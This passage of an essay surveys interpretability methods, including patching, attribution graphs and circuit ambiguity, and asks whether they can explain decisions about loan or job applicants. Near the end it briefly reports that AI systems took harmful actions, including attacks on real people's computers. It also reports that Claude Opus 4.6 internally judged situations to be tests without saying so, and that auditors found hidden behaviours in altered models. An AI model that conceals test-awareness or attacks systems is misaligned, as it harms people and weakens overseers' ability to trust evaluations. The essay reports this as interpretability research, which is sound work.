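The harder loan model is small enough for an analyst to do this by hand. One unit computes max(0, 0.5 × income + debt − 33), which the model subtracts from the original score. With an income of 40, savings of 10 and a debt of 10, the unit outputs 0 and the score is 15. Raising the income to 60 changes the unit's output to 7 and the score to 18. If the analyst keeps the income at 40 but sets the unit's output to 7, the score is 15 − 7 = 8. So the higher income lowers the score by 7 through this unit.

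She can also do the reverse, setting the income to 60 and keeping the unit at 0. The score is then 25, so the direct effect of the income is +10. The two effects add up to the actual change of 3 points. She now knows why a higher income would not get this applicant the loan, which she would not have learned by rerunning the model with different incomes. She has also made the surgical change to a node that Grimsley considered impossible.

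Large networks are harder to divide up. Anderson and colleagues looked for the route by which race affects TabPFN's predictions. They used the COMPAS data and records of young children with a suspected urinary tract infection. They first changed only the race in each record and measured the average change in the predicted probability. Then they switched off one of the network's 12 layers at a time and measured how much of this effect disappeared:

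share removed = 1 − (effect with the layer off / effect with the layer on)

Switching off layer 10 removed the largest share of the effect, only 1.6%, followed by layer 9 at 1.3%. The effect may run through many layers, or the rest of the network may make up for a missing one, as a second arsonist makes up for a first. Either way, switching off parts one at a time doesn't reveal a route that anyone could describe to a defendant. Changing the race in the record had already shown that race mattered, without any inspection of the internals.

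The inspection was more useful for reducing the effect of race. The researchers calculated how layer 10's activations differed between the two versions of a record, and used this difference to shift the activations during new predictions. This reduced the effect in seven of eight tests. In the best one, the average change in probability fell by 0.154, but accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points. In the eighth test, the effect grew by 0.165.

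Shifts like this could help with CVs, where almost any edit changes more than one thing. Karvonen and Marks altered language models' internal computations to reduce the influence of race without rewriting the applications. But Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the direction they found may carry correlated or unrelated information as well as race, so shifting activations along it may also change more than one thing.

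### Tracing a path through a language model

Patching tests one suspected path at a time. The company Anthropic has developed a method that tries to map all the important paths behind one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls these maps attribution graphs.

The units of a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers first train a second network to replace some of the model's layers. This network has many more units, called features, and only a small fraction of them are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a particular country. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers trained replacements with up to 30 million features.

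They then build a graph for one prompt. They add corrections so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model for that prompt. They also hold fixed the model's attention, which determines how information moves from one word to another. The strength of the link from one feature to the next is the first feature's activation times a weight, so a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the next feature. After removing the links and features that matter least, they follow the remaining paths from the prompt to the output.

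In one example, the model had to complete the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N, and it wrote "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each led to features that favour a word's first letter, and then to features that favour "DAG".

The graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. To check, the researchers change a feature's activation in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph's predictions. When they switched off one feature and measured the effect on another, the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the predicted influence (1 would be perfect). Changes made in both models had similar effects one layer later, but the effects differed more over further layers.

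Without the corrections, the largest replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original for 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with at least 80% confidence. Even so, 50% agreement is far too low to trust the replacement to reproduce an arbitrary decision.

Several of the method's limits matter for rejected applicants. One is that it holds attention fixed, so it can miss the main step. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended and gave it three options. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active at option B, but it didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. If an employer asked a model to choose among three applicants, the graph could fail in the same way. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues have since developed a way to explain attention and include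 it in the graphs (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025).

By default, the graphs also show only active features, while a rejection often depends on something missing. To find inactive features that matter, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin. Similarly, an analyst who wanted to know whether a missing certificate mattered would have to compare the CV with and without it, and running both versions would already show her whether the decision changed.

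Even after the less important parts are removed, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for making these graphs, describes them as only "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

### Can several internal accounts pass the same tests?

Competing accounts of a network's internals can all pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example computes "exclusive or", the rule for the grant discussed earlier, which goes to couples in which exactly one partner works.

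A network could compute this rule in several ways. It could check that at least one partner works and that they don't both work. It could also check separately whether only the first works and whether only the second works, and accept either case. Both procedures give the right answer for all four types of couple.

The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each. They found 85 different parts of it that each reproduced the rule perfectly when run alone. Each part had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, which assigned logical steps such as "and" and "or" to its units. They also started with two candidate procedures and searched the network for places that matched them. They found 159 matches, including some for each procedure.

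As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of rival interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number but still left more than one.

This ambiguity makes no difference to the couple. If neither partner works, then on every correct account they would have got the grant if either one had worked, because all the accounts reproduce the same four decisions. The ambiguity matters more to a developer who wants to know which units to change, because rival accounts can place the same step in different units. It also weakens the claim that inspection reveals the real reason for a decision rather than one of many descriptions that fit.

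Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. They also accept that results from tiny networks may not carry over to language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

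### What developers now use inspection for

Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to understand whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour, but it now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

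Lindsey nonetheless says the need for inspection is growing, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. His team investigates why AI systems took particular harmful actions, including attacks on real people's computers, and Anthropic has published some of these investigations. They come close to explaining individual decisions, but developers can put far more effort into one serious incident than an employer can put into each rejected CV.

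Some newer tools produce text that anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had classified its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. They can also reveal that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation. But a model can represent an applicant's gender without using it in the decision, and the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. An auditor would still have to change the gender and check whether the decision changes.

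Other researchers are more optimistic about the networks' own units. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Goodfire, reports that people can describe many of these units concisely and predict when they will be active. Their colleague Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, saying that researchers can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of weights, though he presents his broader theory as a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the results but points out that the field also set out to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations.

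*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether single units are useful in practice. The selected units were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. In hiring, an auditor might similarly discover a preference that nobody had thought to test for, then confirm it by editing CVs.

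These projects serve researchers, developers and auditors, and none was designed to show a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision. Readable scoring systems come much closer, since American lenders already use points to choose the reasons they give applicants, but the law doesn't require those reasons to be difference makers. Inspection also depends on access to the model. An employer that runs an open model on its own computers can use Anthropic's free software, but one that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its weights and can only rerun the CV.
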